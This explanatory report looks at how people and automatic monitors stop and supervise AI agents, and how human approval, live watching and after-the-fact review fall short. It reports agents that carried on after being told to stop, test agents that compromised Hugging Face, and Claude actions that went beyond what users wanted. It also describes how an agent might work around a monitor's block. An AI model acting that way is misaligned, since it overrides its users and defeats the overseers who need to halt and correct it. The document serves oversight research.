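A duty on developers covers only part of what stopping an agent requires. The developer can cut off a model that runs on its own computers, but it usually can't cancel a customer's queued emails or withdraw a login to the customer's database. It also can't reach copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is close to impossible and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises organisations to control the agents they run themselves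 and to keep outside agents away from their systems.

Halting a widely used model could also disrupt critical services, and it isn't settled whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT may order a halt. A workable law would probably have to give each a separate duty. The vendor would need a way to stop the model for a single job or customer, and the customer would need a way to end everything the agent has started on the customer's systems. Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators also require controls in the agent's interface, so that developers can't drop them for convenience or under market pressure. They also suggest that independent evaluators check that the controls work as expected, which for a stop button would mean a drill in which the agent is ordered to stop.

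## Do people supervising AI agents intervene in time?

OpenAI's stop system can take 35 seconds to carry out a stop order, and the total delay also includes the time somebody takes to give the order.

### How far an agent gets

In this invented example, an agent completes one action every 2 seconds. A supervisor notices a mistake 60 seconds after it begins and orders a stop at once, which takes effect 35 seconds later:

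(60 + 35) ÷ 2 = 47.5

The agent completes about 47 actions before it stops. An instant stop would reduce that to 30. If the stop took just as long but the supervisor noticed after 10 seconds instead of 60, the agent would complete 22.

Organisations have taken much longer than a minute to notice what their agents were doing. OpenAI reports that its test agents compromised Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 and that it detected this on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, when even an instant stop would have been too late. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that it contained a 2026 incident in its own testing within an hour of detecting it. That is quick for an organisation, but the agent in the example would complete 1,800 actions in an hour, and the hour doesn't include the time before detection.

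Many agents finish before a slow supervisor could react. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents built on Claude, the company's AI model. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Someone who needs a minute to notice a mistake would be too late for more than half of all turns. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes in early 2026. A supervisor has plenty of time to intervene in a turn that long, but may have stopped watching.

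*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents. In 54 of 60 cases, the chance to intervene came late or not at all, and in 17 of 42, the agent carried on after someone tried to stop it. Like accident reports, these counts cover only cases where something went wrong, so experiments and usage data give a better idea of how well people supervise. That depends on when they look at the agent's work.

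| Form of oversight | What a person can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The action itself | The agent waits and the person answers a stream of prompts |
| Live watching | The rest of the run | The person's attention for as long as the agent works |
| Review afterwards | Further use of a faulty result | Time to reconstruct what the agent did |

### Approving each action

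Approval should reduce the 47 actions to none, because the agent waits for an answer. But this works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

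| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The tester and the monitor disagreed 806 times, and the tester was right in six of those cases. So p, the chance that the human is right in a conflict, was below 1%. But this figure applies only to dangerous commands. When the two disagree about a harmless command, the monitor has usually raised a false alarm and the human is right.

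Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habit, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may just be the ones who click quickly. Developers protecting their own systems may do better, since the testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

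Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The two rates also aren't strictly comparable, because people may reject a plan over taste as well as safety, but they suggest that people think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue, and an agent that treats it as a sign of trust may be mistaken.

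Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a permission prompt would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

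Requiring constant approval also slows the agent down. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent may act freely, also reduces approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. People might read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure does not measure this.

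### Watching the agent work

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded how 20 people worked with a web agent on 20 tasks each, such as finding a flight or a job advertisement. The agent highlighted each step before taking it, and the user could pause it or take over at any time. The researchers measured three things that matter for timing:

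- intervention frequency, the number of interventions divided by all steps
- position, the average point in the task at which the human's steps fall, with 1 as the end
- handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step

Suppose the agent takes the first five steps of a ten-step task, the user takes the sixth and seventh, and the agent finishes. The frequency is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, the position is (0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.65, and the handback rate is 1. Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by these measures and the ratio of human to agent steps.

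| Group | How often they intervene | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent does nearly everything |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They nearly always hand back control |

Some people intervened late because they had only just discovered a preference, not because they were inattentive. People who had asked for toothpaste, for example, realised they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. The measures show when people intervened but not when they should have, so a user who rarely intervened may have had a reliable agent or may have missed its mistakes. The published figures for human steps also conflict (1,476 in one place, but averages in another that imply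 about 500), so the patterns are more trustworthy than the amounts.

An agent that could predict when its user would want to intervene could pause at the right moment. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on 251 steps, 37 of which involved an intervention. The best model identified eight of the 37 and raised eight false alarms. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as if it had never predicted an intervention. Still, sixteen people rated an agent with this kind of prediction 36.8% higher on average than the original agent, which suggests that they cared more about being interrupted less often than about being interrupted at the right moment.

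*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision on 16 manipulative websites, each built with one trick, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator. Letting the video run counted as approval. On ten of the sites, the trick was avoided more often under supervision than when people did the task themselves. It was avoided equally often on four and less often on two. For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. People often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even when they had not spotted the trick.

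When Operator ran unsupervised, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Its supervisors did worst on those five, with success rates of 25% to 82%, compared with over 90% for the rest. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, but the pattern suggests that asking the user at the right time is not enough if the user misses the trick.

Supervisors also looked at less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." The robot operators who stared at the video and missed the low-battery signal had similarly narrowed their attention.

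Few people want to watch an agent continuously. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was searching the wrong folder. But most found the running logs hard to follow, and 11 switched to other work while they waited. One participant regularly missed the moment when the agent finished, even while watching for it.

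With experience, users rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% at around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's interpretation, that users shift towards active monitoring, is plausible, but some of the increase would happen without closer monitoring, because people who approve every step can refuse at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not measure how many mistakes went uninterrupted.

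### Reviewing the work afterwards

A reviewer can take as long as necessary, at least if the result has not yet been sent or used. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The built-in checks passed, although testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error. Despite a warning that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects.

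Reviewers went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, for instance by running examples or asking the agent to check its own code. These efforts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and the reviewers misread it in five of those. They missed the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that triggers a second opinion only when the reviewer feels unsure would have missed most of these 43 cases.

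Clearer reports do not necessarily help people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that a web agent had found. They judged 73% correctly with an ordinary log of the agent's steps and 77% with a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. With the display, they identified errors faster (230 seconds instead of 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). In an earlier round, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, and a tidy account of the work can make that mistake more likely.

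Reviewers also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that as reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for agent-written code rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. The agents received updates over the same period, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

When review fails, an error can spread widely before anyone checks again. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from Lovable, an app-building service, that wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

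### What carries over from pilots and drivers

The findings on complacency carry over best to AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found a possible sign that complacency sets in quickly when people supervise a coding agent. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is tentative.

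Surprise may matter less for people supervising AI agents than for pilots. The airline pilots surprised by a stall in the simulator had to work out what was happening while the aircraft was falling. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, an obvious failure made people look more closely, and the faulty code did not change while they examined it. A supervisor whose agent is deleting live records is more like the pilots. None of these experiments tested that situation, so there is little reason to assume that supervisors would cope better than the pilots did.

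It is plausible but unproven that people lose programming skill through lack of practice when AI agents write their code. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. In the experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programming skill therefore seems to matter for supervision, but only a study over months or years could show whether using agents erodes it.

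The biggest difference is that an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often pause safely. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its systems are irreversible. This gives supervisors a longer time budget than pilots have, but not an unlimited one. If the estimate applied to the agent that completes 47 actions before it stops, and each action carried the same risk, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be:

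1 − 0.992⁴⁷ ≈ 31%

### Monitors that stop first

Since pausing an agent usually does little harm and people are slow to notice problems, there is a good case for having an automatic monitor stop the agent first and a person review the decision afterwards. The monitor can check an action before it takes effect, and in Anthropic's experiment its success rate stayed level however long the session lasted.

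The drawback is false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in which a fast check flags anything suspicious and a slower check then reconsiders whatever was flagged. Anthropic measured the rate of false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and the rate of missed dangers on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table applies those rates to 100,000 actions, assuming for illustration that 100 of them are dangerous.

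| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions stopped | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of stops that are justified | About 1% | About 17% |

The second check lets ten more dangerous actions through but avoids about 8,100 needless stops. That is a good tradeoff unless a dangerous action does more than about 800 times as much harm as a needless stop. Losing a file that anyone can restore almost certainly does less harm than that, but losing a hospital's only copy of its patient records could easily do more, so one threshold should not apply to every tool.

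Even the lower false alarm rate adds up over a long task. If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a stop, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 actions is:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If Claude waited for a person at every stop, more than half of such tasks would stall for no reason. With both checks, five in six questions would be false alarms, and people would probably start clicking through them, as doctors do with drug alerts. Auto mode therefore blocks only the suspicious action and lets Claude look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

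An agent that is allowed to continue may reach the same harmful result by another route. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and the limits of three and 20 are there in case it does. For severe actions, such as deleting a production database, pausing the whole agent at the first alarm seems safer.

The monitor missed 17% of the 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A request to clean up some code, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. Only the user knows what they meant, so these are good cases for asking the user, provided that the question describes the consequences and is not one of dozens.

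Evidence from real use is encouraging but less reliable than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

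In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks hidden in the material agents read. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. This would protect the user even when both the monitor and the person miss the problem, but it also rules out some of the work people want agents to do. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review where important infrastructure is at stake.

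Often nobody is available to ask, for instance when an agent works overnight. Claude Code then ends the process once it reaches the limit on blocked actions. A false alarm can waste a night's work, but the system does not have to wait for someone to wake up and take over.
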